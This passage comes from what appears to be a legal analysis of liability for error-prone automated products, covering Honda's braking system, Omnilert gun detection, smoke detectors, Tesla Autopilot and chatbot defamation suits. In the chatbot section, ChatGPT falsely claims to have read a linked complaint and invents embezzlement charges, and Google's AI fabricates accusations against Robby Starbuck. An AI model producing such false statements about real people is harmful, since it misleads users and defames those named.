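The *Cadena* classes sought compensation for overpaying for cars with a hidden defect, not for injuries. To measure the overpayment, their experts proposed a conjoint survey, which asks people to choose among hypothetical products with different features and prices. The experts would use those choices to estimate how much less a buyer would pay after learning about the false stops. One plaintiff had never experienced a false stop and knew of the problem only from his wife. Fitzgerald ruled that this plaintiff could still have a claim if his car had the defect when he bought it.

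The case therefore provides little information about how dangerous the false stops were. Fitzgerald excluded Hoover's opinions on safety because Hoover's report contained no findings on the subject. Someone injured when a following car hit a Honda that had braked for no reason would have to prove much more about that particular stop. However, they could sue in strict liability, which generally does not cover purely financial losses.

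Fitzgerald thought one trial could deal with all the cars because they shared the same software, but this argument does not always succeed. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati threw out the certification of ten statewide classes in a similar case against Nissan, holding that the trial judge had not analyzed the issues rigorously enough, according to Nissan's law firm, Faegre Drinker (2024).

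### The verdict of March 2026

Honda's lawyer told jurors in closing arguments on March 27 that the system was not "perfect" but was not defective under industry standards (Varona, 2026, *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told*). Honda also argued that an imperfect system can still prevent rear-end collisions.

Neither argument would normally be enough in an injury case alleging a design defect if the claimant could propose a feasible change that prevents nearly as many collisions with fewer false stops. If no such change existed, the collisions the braking system prevents would count for much more.

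On March 31, after a two-week trial, the jury found that the plaintiffs, by then two classes in California and New York, had not proved breach of contract under either state's statutes. But the jurors deadlocked on a claim under a California consumer protection law, according to the Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026). Honda applauded the decision, and the Miami Herald (2026) treated it as a victory for the company. Honda did win the contract claims, but a deadlock ordinarily leaves plaintiffs free to seek a second trial on the undecided claim.

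The partial verdict does not establish that Honda's rate of false stops was acceptable. The jurors may have thought the stops were rare or mild, or that the plaintiffs had not proved a shared defect.

### No alert at Antioch High School

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and wounded another student, Antonyous Henin, before killing himself. The school board had approved a $1 million contract for AI detection software in 2023, NDTV reports. Omnilert's software gave no alert before the gunfire. It was running on cameras throughout the school, including one in the cafeteria, according to WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*.

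Henin sued Omnilert on May 1, 2026, in the Davidson County Circuit Court. *Legal Brief* (2026), a column in the trade magazine Security Business, lists his claims as defective design, failure to warn, negligent misrepresentation and violations of Tennessee's consumer protection statute. According to Ars Technica, Henin alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known that the software could fail because of camera placement, the gun's distance from the camera, the camera's angle, the lighting, or how much of the gun was visible. A school district spokesman said that the gunman had not been close enough to a camera.

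Distance makes a gun harder to detect because the gun spans fewer pixels in the image. If a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a 90-degree view, it shows a strip 10 meters across at a distance of 5 meters, and a handgun 18 centimeters long spans about 35 pixels. At 20 meters, the strip is 40 meters across and the same gun spans about nine pixels. If the gunman points the gun toward the camera or partly covers it with his hand, even fewer pixels show it, and it may look much like a phone.

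Under Tennessee's product liability statute, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonably prudent manufacturer who knew of its danger would not have sold it. Under the second test, the maker is presumed to know of the danger, so Omnilert could not defend itself by claiming it did not know its miss rate. Henin would still have to persuade a jury that a prudent company would have held the software back or changed it. He could propose that each camera be checked when the system is installed, and that the school be given a map of where the software cannot reliably detect a gun. This would be inexpensive and would add no false alarms.

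Henin is also suing System Integrations, the Tennessee company that installed the system, for negligence in placing and configuring the cameras. The same model can have very different miss rates in two schools, so a rate that Omnilert measured with well-placed cameras may not match the rate at Antioch. Omnilert may blame the installer for the difference, and the installer may reply that it lacked adequate instructions. But Omnilert sold its software for use with cameras that schools already had, so it could have foreseen that some would be badly placed.

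### What Omnilert advertised

According to the lawsuit, Omnilert advertised that its software could detect firearms "before a shot is fired" and offered "unparalleled reliability". Neither phrase gives a detection rate, but the first creates a fairly specific expectation, which could help Henin in a court that asks what an ordinary consumer would expect.

Henin's lawyers allege that after the shooting, Omnilert removed "unparalleled reliability", "saves lives" and other phrases from its website and added a disclosure that the system could produce "false alerts" and needed people to verify its detections, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. They see the changes as an admission that the earlier claims were misleading. Security Business considers it an open question whether a jury may hear about the changes, because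 later repairs usually can't be used to prove a defect. The new disclosure concerns false positives, but Henin was hurt because the system missed the gun.

The school district bought the software, and Henin may never have seen the advertising. To connect the advertising to his injury, he could argue that the district relied on the cameras and so went without other protection. The school had no traditional metal detectors at the time, and within days of the shooting the district installed walk-through weapons scanners made by another company, Evolv. These scanners can find a gun under clothing, which a camera cannot. A court would probably regard them as a different product, not an alternative design for Omnilert's software, but they are good evidence of what the district could have bought. Escalante's parents have sued the district, partly because the system failed to identify the gun, according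 to the Nashville Scene.

### Whether an alert would have come in time

Henin says in NewsChannel 5's *Antioch High shooting survivor sues AI gun detection companies* that the first shot hit him. An alert one second after that shot would not have prevented his injury, even if it had helped others.

He therefore has to prove a chain of events. The gun must have been visible to a camera early enough, a better system must have recognized it, the alert must have reached people in the cafeteria, and Henin must have been able to get out of the way. Suppose each of these steps was 80 percent likely if the ones before it had happened. The chance of all four is

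0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

A claimant normally has to show that a better design would more likely than not have prevented the injury, and 41 percent is not enough. Camera footage could settle the first step, and an expert could settle the second by running the footage through another system. If the gunman drew and fired within a second or two, even a perfect detector would not have helped.

### What a lower threshold would cost

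Henin could also argue that Omnilert set its threshold too high. At a lower threshold, the software would report a faint, distant shape that might be a gun, but it would also report more phones, umbrellas and drill batons.

Guns are so rare in schools that false alerts far outnumber real ones. Suppose a district's cameras capture 100,000 views a day of people holding something, and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, or ten a day. Suppose also that a gun comes into view once in ten years, and that the software has an 80 percent chance of catching it. If lowering the alert threshold raises that chance to 90 percent and false alerts to 100 a day, the district gets 16,200 more false alerts in each 180-day school year and catches, on average, one more gun per century.

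False alerts in schools can themselves be dangerous. In October 2025, Omnilert's software mistook a 16-year-old's bag of chips for a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police officers arrived with their guns drawn and handcuffed him. School security staff had already reviewed and canceled the alert, but the principal did not realize this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support.

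A claimant would do better to propose two thresholds. The software would send an image to a reviewer if it scored above the lower threshold, and would sound an alarm by itself only if the image scored above the higher one. If each review takes ten seconds, 100 alerts a day would take only about 17 minutes to review. But the reviewer would see well over 100,000 harmless objects for every gun and might dismiss the real one from habit. Review would also delay the alarm, and Henin's case may depend on seconds.

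### A second sensor in a smoke detector

Iowa's Supreme Court considered a smoke detector's misses in *Mercer v. Pittway Corp* (2000). In January 1993, a baby monitor caught fire in a Davenport bedroom where three-year-old Bradley Mercer and his eighteen-month-old brother, Travis, were sleeping. Bradley died, and Travis suffered burns over about half his body. Their parents testified that they had heard no alarm from the detector at the top of the stairs, although a neighbor heard one. They sued BRK Brands, the leading manufacturer of smoke detectors.

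The Mercers owned BRK's most popular model, an ionization detector, which keeps a small electric current flowing through charged air and sounds when smoke particles reduce the current. It responds quickly to the small particles from flaming fires. A photoelectric detector, which senses light scattered by smoke, is better at detecting the larger particles typical of smoldering fires. Experts for both sides seem to have agreed that the Mercers' fire was flaming but that the burning plastic gave off large particles. According to the parents, the detector had missed a kind of smoke that its maker knew it was slow to sense.

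BRK answered that its detector met the industry's test standard, UL 217. Some customers returned detectors that they said had ignored smoke, and none of these failed the standard's smoke box test. This suggests that the individual units were sound, but it does not show that the design was. One of the parents' experts testified that the test used the small particles that ionization detectors sense well. A company that tests a vision model only on images like those it trained on will get similarly reassuring results. The court held that meeting the standard did not by itself prove that the detector was state of the art, because the issue was what BRK could feasibly have done.

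BRK already sold a detector that combined both sensors. McGiverin called this the most relevant evidence on whether the cheaper model was unreasonably dangerous, and held that the design claim had properly gone to the jury. The ionization model cost $6 to $10 and the combination model about $30. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, an extra $20 per detector is worth paying when the combination model prevents at least one more death for every 500,000 detectors. But at $30 each, some families would buy fewer detectors or none. The children's father had considered buying more for the upper floor and felt he could not afford them.

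The second sensor also had a drawback. BRK's experts testified that each sensor in the combination model was less sensitive than it would be in its own detector, to avoid nuisance alarms. Arithmetic shows why a designer would do this. Suppose two sensors with independent errors each miss 10 percent of fires and raise a false alarm on 1 percent of days.

| When the alarm sounds | Fires missed | Days with a false alarm |
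|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone triggers it | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors triggers it | 1% | about 2% |
| Both sensors must agree | 19% | 0.01% |

Letting either sensor trigger the alarm prevents most misses but doubles the false alarms, though the designer can reduce those by making each sensor less sensitive. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms but causes more misses. This suited Boeing's MCAS because a false activation was the greater danger. A claimant hurt by a false stop would propose requiring radar and camera to agree before the car brakes hard, and the maker would reply that such a car would hit more pedestrians.

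According to the pamphlet supplied with the detector, smoke detectors might not go off, or might not give warning early enough, in as many as 35 percent of fires. McGiverin held that a jury could still find this warning inadequate. The main reasons the pamphlet listed for these failures, such as dead batteries and closed doors, did not apply to the Mercers, and it did not mention that ionization detectors were slower to sense some fires. BRK's acting chief executive testified that explaining the difference would confuse consumers. On McGiverin's reasoning, a gun detection company that published an overall miss rate might still have to tell schools that most of the misses occur at a distance.

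The court nevertheless overturned the verdict and ordered a new trial. The jury had awarded $8.8 million in compensation, attributing half to the baby monitor's maker, and $12.5 million in punitive damages against BRK. The trial judge had admitted 363 complaints about detectors that failed to respond to smoke, but BRK had received only 116 of them before the fire, and some concerned detectors with no battery. McGiverin required the parents to show that each complaint involved a working, properly installed detector that smoke had reached. Someone suing over a missed gun would likewise need to show that earlier misses happened for a similar reason.

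McGiverin also ruled out punitive damages. BRK knew of the detector's weakness and kept selling it, but reasonable people could disagree about the model's risks and benefits, so no jury could find the willful disregard for safety that Iowa law requires. Selling a product with a known error rate is not malicious in itself, although the company may still have to compensate the people hurt.

Regulators later required the design that the Mercers had wanted BRK to use. From April 2010, every new or replacement smoke detector in Iowa had to contain both kinds of sensor, according to the Ames Fire Department's *Smoke Detector Fact Sheet* (2010). The state's current rule, published by the Iowa Legislature (2025), refers instead to the eighth and ninth editions of UL 217 and lets existing dual-sensor alarms stay in use. Those editions test alarms with both smoldering foam and cooking smoke, so a maker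 cannot pass just by making its alarm more sensitive.

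## Tesla's Autopilot in Benavides v. Tesla

The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* sued mainly over where Tesla let drivers use its Autopilot system and how the car checked that they were watching the road. Unlike the Mercers' claim about the sensor in their smoke detector, theirs was not mainly about the software itself. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a young woman's death, and Tesla has appealed.

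### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot consisted of Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages its speed and following distance. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes such systems as Level 2, meaning the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for the car.

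Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee was on the phone trying to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection near Key Largo and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. The Tahoe struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

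According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. Away from highways, the cruise control limited the speed to 45 miles per hour, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62. About a minute before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert.

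An earlier alarm might have given the driver enough time to stop. The car registered the stop sign from 61 meters away. If the Tahoe was about 42 meters beyond the sign, as it was when Tesla's expert rebuilt the scene on a test track, the car still had roughly 103 meters to go, or 3.7 seconds at 62 miles per hour. A driver alerted at that point who took a second and a half to react would have covered about 42 meters before braking. Hard braking from that speed takes about 50 meters, so the driver could just have stopped in time.

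The plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, thought the car had probably failed to react because of the Tahoe's angle, the poor light, the car's speed and a lack of information about the lane. Tesla (2025) instead argued in its post-trial motion that automatic braking in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. It said the detections came from a "shadow mode", software that gathered data for future features and could not brake or steer. On this account, the car detected the Tahoe, but Tesla had not designed it to act on such a detection. The two sides also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off automatic braking.

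### The driver as the cross-check

Tesla relied on the driver to catch Autopilot's errors, much as Boeing had relied on pilots. The car checked that the driver was paying attention by measuring the turning force of hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it gave warnings, and after three warnings it disabled Autopilot. Tesla called this a strikeout, which the driver could end by shifting into park and then back into drive.

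McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He typically restarted Autopilot within two and a half minutes. On the night of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. The car recorded all of this, but Tesla did not restrict his use of the system.

In the last 20 seconds before the crash, the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel and so treated him as attentive, although he was looking for his phone. Tesla concluded that better monitoring was irrelevant to this crash, while the plaintiffs concluded that the car was measuring the wrong thing. In 2017, after investigating an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB had called steering force a "poor surrogate" for a driver's attention. It recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, find better ways of sensing attention and limit their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they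 were designed for.

The driver's attention greatly affects the risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the software fails to react to one hazard in 1,000, and an attentive driver fails to react to one in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on one hazard in 100,000. If drivers who trust the software look away more often and miss one hazard in ten, both fail on one in 10,000. The risk is then ten times as high with the same software.

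The plaintiffs therefore did not have to show that the software should never miss a parked vehicle. They could accept that it would sometimes fail and argue that Tesla should have kept it off roads where it was likely to fail and made sure someone was watching when it did.

### The ruling before trial

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo brought four claims: defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims. The manufacturing claim did not match the plaintiffs' main complaints, which applied to every car of this design. The misrepresentation claim failed because Tesla did not owe the plaintiffs the direct duty such a claim requires, according to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defense side.

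Tesla's publicity still counted against the company. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert on the safety of autonomous systems, used it to show what an ordinary consumer would expect. Tesla had told viewers in a 2016 commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, its chief executive, had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

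On the warning claim, Tesla argued that everyone knows driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which was less obvious. McGee had testified that he knew he was responsible for the car but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Stempel (2025) reported that the claim also survived because drivers might have trouble finding the warnings in a manual they could read only on the car's touchscreen.

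Bloom let the plaintiffs argue three design defects: that drivers could use Autopilot outside its operational design domain (the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work), that the monitoring of drivers was too weak, and that the car did not warn McGee or brake after it detected obstacles. Only the third theory challenged how the software itself responded.

Florida law made this last theory much easier to bring. Tesla objected that Moore could not name any other car that would have braked. Bloom replied that Moore did not have to, because *Aubin* let the plaintiffs rely on consumer expectations without proving an alternative design. A jury could decide that an ordinary driver would expect at least a warning from a car that had detected an obstacle. The theory would probably have failed in a state that follows section 2(b).

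### The evidence about alternatives

The plaintiffs proposed alternative designs, and their strongest evidence was for restricting where Autopilot could run. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was meant for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road was a two-lane country road with cross traffic, pedestrians and no center divider. The car could tell what class of road it was on, and the software already had a state in which Autosteer was "unavailable". Tesla's own expert admitted that the company could have limited Autopilot to its design domain. Tesla already prevented drivers from using the system with a door open, a seatbelt unfastened or the headlights off.

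General Motors had taken this step with Super Cruise, which worked only on certain highways. Restricting a system by location is called geofencing. Geofencing resembles the detector that switches itself off at dusk, except that here a competitor, General Motors, was already selling a car with the restriction.

For driver monitoring, Cummings proposed a camera aimed at the driver's face, and Moore proposed disabling Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. Under Moore's rule, McGee's strikeout earlier in the drive would have left him without Autopilot at the intersection. Tesla answered that week-long suspensions would have changed the timing of all his earlier strikeouts, so nobody could know what would have happened that day. Bloom called this argument persuasive but left the question to the jury. She reasoned that McGee would either have driven more carefully to avoid losing Autopilot,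 or driven as before and probably lost it.

Moore had little support for his opinion that suspensions change behavior. His self-described empirical study was a set of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed that this was hardly a study, but she let him testify from experience. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a week-long suspension itself, which made it awkward for the company to argue that nothing suggested the policy would work. But she excluded his opinions that Tesla should have trained its customers better and that releasing unfinished "beta" software was dangerous, because he had not explained either opinion.

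The plaintiffs' evidence was weakest in connecting these changes to McGee's behavior. Both experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Moore's best answer was that a driver who has to steer can't look away for long without leaving the lane. That is plausible, but it is based on common sense rather than measurement.

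The braking evidence favored Tesla. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, drove a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo toward the side of a parked vehicle at night at about 60 miles per hour. Tesla said the tests showed that none of the cars could have avoided the crash. Bloom let the jury hear about these tests, although Harrington had left the cars' driver-assistance systems off. She excluded his daylight tests, in which the cars approached the rear of a target at 25 miles per hour, because they were too different from the crash.

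### The verdict and the driver's share of fault

The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at roughly $130 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee was not a defendant. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had sued him separately and that he had settled.

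Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had told the emergency operator "I wasn't looking", and he admitted that he could have stopped if he had been. But under Florida law an injury can have several causes, and a manufacturer can be liable if its defect was a substantial factor. The plaintiffs also argued that a manufacturer must guard against carelessness it can foresee. Looking away from the road is among the most foreseeable mistakes a driver using a driver-assistance system can make, and Tesla had a record of McGee making it repeatedly.

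The driver's fault therefore reduced the compensation Tesla owed but did not remove its liability. It would probably have mattered more if McGee had been the plaintiff. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders who had done nothing wrong.

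Dividing the fault also affects how much a company gains by preventing an error. Suppose a cross-check on the hazard detector would prevent $10 of harm per detector per year and cost $5. A jury weighing risk against utility would count the full $10 and might well find a detector without the cross-check defective. But if users always bear 67 percent of the fault, adding the cross-check saves the company only $3.30 in compensation, less than it spends. Punitive damages can make up the difference, though Florida law reserves them for conduct much worse than a poor trade-off.

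In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Tesla had made its main arguments in the motion that Bloom rejected, and business groups repeated many of them in briefs filed on July 9, 2026.

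Tesla challenges the experts' testimony because the verdict depends on it. Florida requires expert testimony to prove a design defect, so if the appeals court decides that Moore and Cummings were only speculating, Tesla wins. The company argues that neither expert named a 2019 car with all the features they wanted, and that neither had any real basis for thinking those features would have changed McGee's behavior. The second argument is much stronger. A claimant doesn't need to identify one car with every improvement if a single improvement would have prevented the crash. But nobody tested whether drivers like McGee look up more when Autopilot is off, and the appeals court may think such a test was needed.

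Tesla also relies on what other carmakers were doing. It says that more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019 and that only the Cadillac CT6 had geofencing. The CT6 let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so Cadillac had a special reason to limit the roads where the system could be used. Only four models had a camera to monitor the driver. Tesla finds it implausible that almost every such system on the market was defective.

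Before trial, the plaintiffs answered that the NTSB would not have recommended these safeguards if they were not feasible. Florida law requires juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made, and Bloom treated compliance with industry standards as evidence for the maker but not as a complete defense. The German court in the BMW case likewise refused to treat industry custom as decisive. The verdict also does not necessarily mean that other makers' models were defective. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with an unusual degree of control over the car, and that its name encouraged people to trust it too much. Other makers generally chose more modest names.

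The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, objects to any duty to adopt features that were not standard. The Chamber argues that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding several more, and that companies will leave such technologies out if that is the law. It adds that consumers in 2019 did not expect a car to limit where they could use Autopilot or to watch them with a camera.

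This is a serious worry, since a Model S without Autopilot would have given the plaintiffs much less to complain about. But it assumes that Autopilot only adds safety to whatever the driver was already doing. The plaintiffs argued that it changed what drivers did, and a company that introduces a feature is responsible for its new risks as well as its benefits. The argument about expectations also helps Tesla less than it seems to. Few people expect a geofence, just as few expect a particular wheel bracket, but they may still expect a car not to offer automatic steering on a road where its maker thinks the steering is unsafe.

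The business groups have a stronger argument about trade-offs. A car that braked for every object outside its lane would have made more false stops. Tesla says NHTSA's tests at the time treated a warning about a vehicle in another lane as a mistake. Geofencing and driver monitoring carry no risk of sudden braking, but Tesla says geofencing would have kept a useful safety system off many roads and slowed its improvement by reducing the data it collected. The plaintiffs replied that they were demanding "a far less deadly" car, not a perfect one.

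The punitive award looks most vulnerable. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns against large punitive awards, notes that Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of misconduct comparable to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, citing evidence that the system met industry standards. The attorneys general of the three states in the circuit asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, a little under $130 million, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The Iowa court that ruled out punitive damages over the smoke detector would probably have been sympathetic to Tesla, because reasonable engineers could disagree about geofencing in 2019. The plaintiffs can answer that the NTSB had warned Tesla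 two years before the crash.

No decision or settlement in the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Tesla has been settling similar cases. In September it avoided a jury trial by settling a suit over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S hit a parked fire truck and the Model S driver was killed, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

### How far the case reaches

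Because Bloom did not require an alternative design, she did not have to decide whether geofencing or better monitoring met section 2(b). Geofencing probably could have met it. It was feasible, a competitor was selling it, and it would have left Autopilot fully usable on the highways it was meant for. That last point matters in Texas and New Jersey, where the alternative must not substantially impair the product's function. A claimant who cannot show how to make a model more accurate can still propose limiting where it runs or checking that the person supervising it is paying attention. Such a proposal is most convincing when the maker has documented the conditions in which the model works, as Tesla did in its manual, and can detect when the user has left them.

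A company can't avoid the argument by leaving the limits out of its manual. If its tests show that errors cluster in certain conditions, a claimant can use those records instead. A human check counts for little if it measures only whether the person is present. A reviewer who approves every alert within a second isn't examining them, just as a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road.

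A jury's verdict sets no precedent. The jurors in this case heard several theories, including ones based on the missing geofence, the warnings and the braking, and the award does not show which they accepted or whether they all relied on the same one. Tesla argues that it should get a new trial if even one of those theories lacked sufficient evidence. Bloom's rulings are more useful to other claimants because they give reasons, but no other judge has to follow them. If the Eleventh Circuit upholds the verdict, federal judges in Florida will have guidance on how to apply the state's law to driver-assistance software, though Florida's own courts will remain free to disagree.

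## Chatbots with false answers and failed safeguards

Like Tesla with Autopilot, OpenAI relied on ChatGPT users to catch its mistakes. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation lawsuit over a false answer from the chatbot. The court had to decide whether a company is at fault for offering a chatbot that it knows will sometimes invent things. It did not consider whether ChatGPT was defective, because product liability law mostly covers injuries to people and property. Other courts now have cases in which a chatbot's replies allegedly contributed to a user's death.

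### A lawsuit that did not exist

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights news site, used it to summarize a legal complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl sat on the foundation's board.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts that Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new session and pasted only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When he entered the link again, ChatGPT described a case about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. When he entered it a third time, ChatGPT named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and friend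 of Riehl's. Walters had never been the treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

OpenAI warned users under the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and told them in its terms of use to check the output. Riehl had the real complaint, found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters each typed in the same words, and the error did not recur.

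### Knowing that a product makes mistakes

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out the court's three reasons for ruling against Walters. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, having seen the warnings, would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had admitted he suffered no harm. Any one of these reasons would have ended the case, so it was a poor test of the law.

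The part of the ruling about fault matters most for known error rates. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters argued that OpenAI knew its system invented facts and kept running it. He quoted Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying that he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". The court replied that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake", according to the passages quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Under Walters's rule, the court said, a developer that operated a large language model would be liable for every error, however careful the developer had been. That would be strict liability, but Georgia's defamation law requires at least negligence.

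OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, testified that all the major language models make such errors and that OpenAI had made extensive efforts to reduce them. Walters called no expert to contradict him. The law firm Covington quotes the court's finding that Walters had "identified no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher" in OpenAI's position would have used.

Claimants who cannot prove an alternative design lose for much the same reason. Walters showed that the error was foreseeable but did not show what OpenAI should have done about it, short of withdrawing ChatGPT. James Parish had the same problem in his case over his brother's trampoline. In a product case, a judge could not object that the claimant was asking for strict liability, since product liability law often provides it, but under section 2(b) the claimant would still have to prove that a better design was available.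 In California, by contrast, OpenAI would have had to justify its design.

Walters might have been able to propose a design change. White said it was not technically feasible for a developer to monitor the accuracy of a model's answers as it produces them. That is a good objection to checking every answer, but a much narrower rule would have helped here. The version of ChatGPT Riehl used had no internet connection, so any claim to have read a linked page was bound to be false. OpenAI could have programmed ChatGPT to give the same correct reply it first gave Riehl whenever a message contained only a link. An engineer would have to say whether that was practical in 2023, but it sounds inexpensive and would have inconvenienced few users.

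The court also cited White's opinion that Riehl had contributed to the error through his prompting and by ignoring ChatGPT's statements about its limits. This would matter less in a product case, because makers have to allow for foreseeable carelessness and can expect people to ask a chatbot the same thing twice.

The warnings would probably matter less too, because a design claim, unlike a defamation claim, does not depend on what a reader took the statement to mean. Another weakness in the decision, noted on Goldman's blog, is that the court judged OpenAI by an industry standard that such a dominant company largely sets itself. The German court in the BMW case and the Iowa court in the smoke detector case both refused to treat industry standards as decisive.

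### An error the company had been told about

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements its AI tools produced about him between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. The court refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a Delaware judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether the claimant could conceivably win.

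Google relied on *Walters*, but the judge replied that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including unrebutted expert testimony. She could not yet consider Google's disclaimers, because the complaint didn't mention them and she did not know who had seen them. Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but she wrote in a footnote that she knew of no binding authority requiring this in a complaint. A claimant in Delaware can therefore get past the complaint stage without proposing a fix, but may still lose once the evidence is in.

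Starbuck also had a better argument than Walters about what the company knew. He had complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department before the first of the 22 statements. Walters had told OpenAI nothing before he sued. A company that knows its model makes mistakes at some rate may not know whom the next one will hurt. After a specific complaint, it can block answers that link that person to that accusation. Such a block might suppress true statements about him or about someone else with the same name, but it does not require the company to solve the general problem of false answers. The contents of Starbuck's letters are not yet in evidence, so it is unclear how much Google learned from them.

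Some of his other evidence is weak. He alleges that Google's AI generated responses stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had been deliberately engineered to harm him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot he accused of constantly making things up. The judge let the allegations stand because they might conceivably be true. Google's records would be a much better source for how many people saw the statements, and a court would need them to calculate any error rate.

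### Why language models invent facts

White testified that no company had eliminated false answers. Whether anyone could is partly a mathematical question, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tried to answer it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper uses the common industry term "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood.

Their main result concerns the base model, which is what a developer has after training a model to imitate a large body of text and before adjusting it to give helpful answers. They compare writing statements with judging them. Suppose someone makes a test set in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training text and half are random errors. The model sorts them according to the probability it gives each one, and anything above a fixed threshold counts as valid. If E is the number of possible errors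 and V the number of possible valid statements, the threshold is 1/E. Then

share of output that is false ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model's output exceeds the threshold and how often real text does. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps δ small.

The model can make two kinds of sorting mistake, and both lead it to write falsehoods. If it rates a false statement above the threshold, it will produce that statement with a probability of more than 1/E. If it rates a valid statement too low, the missing probability goes to other statements, and most of it goes to errors when they greatly outnumber valid statements. The formula multiplies by two because each half of the test set carries half the weight in the sorting error.

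Birthdays are a good example because nobody can work one out from a pattern, and each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the authors expect the base model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They rely on a method devised by Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. The full theorem subtracts small corrections, which lower the minimum to about 19 percent for a perfectly calibrated model with a billion training examples. This minimum applies even if the training text contains no mistakes.

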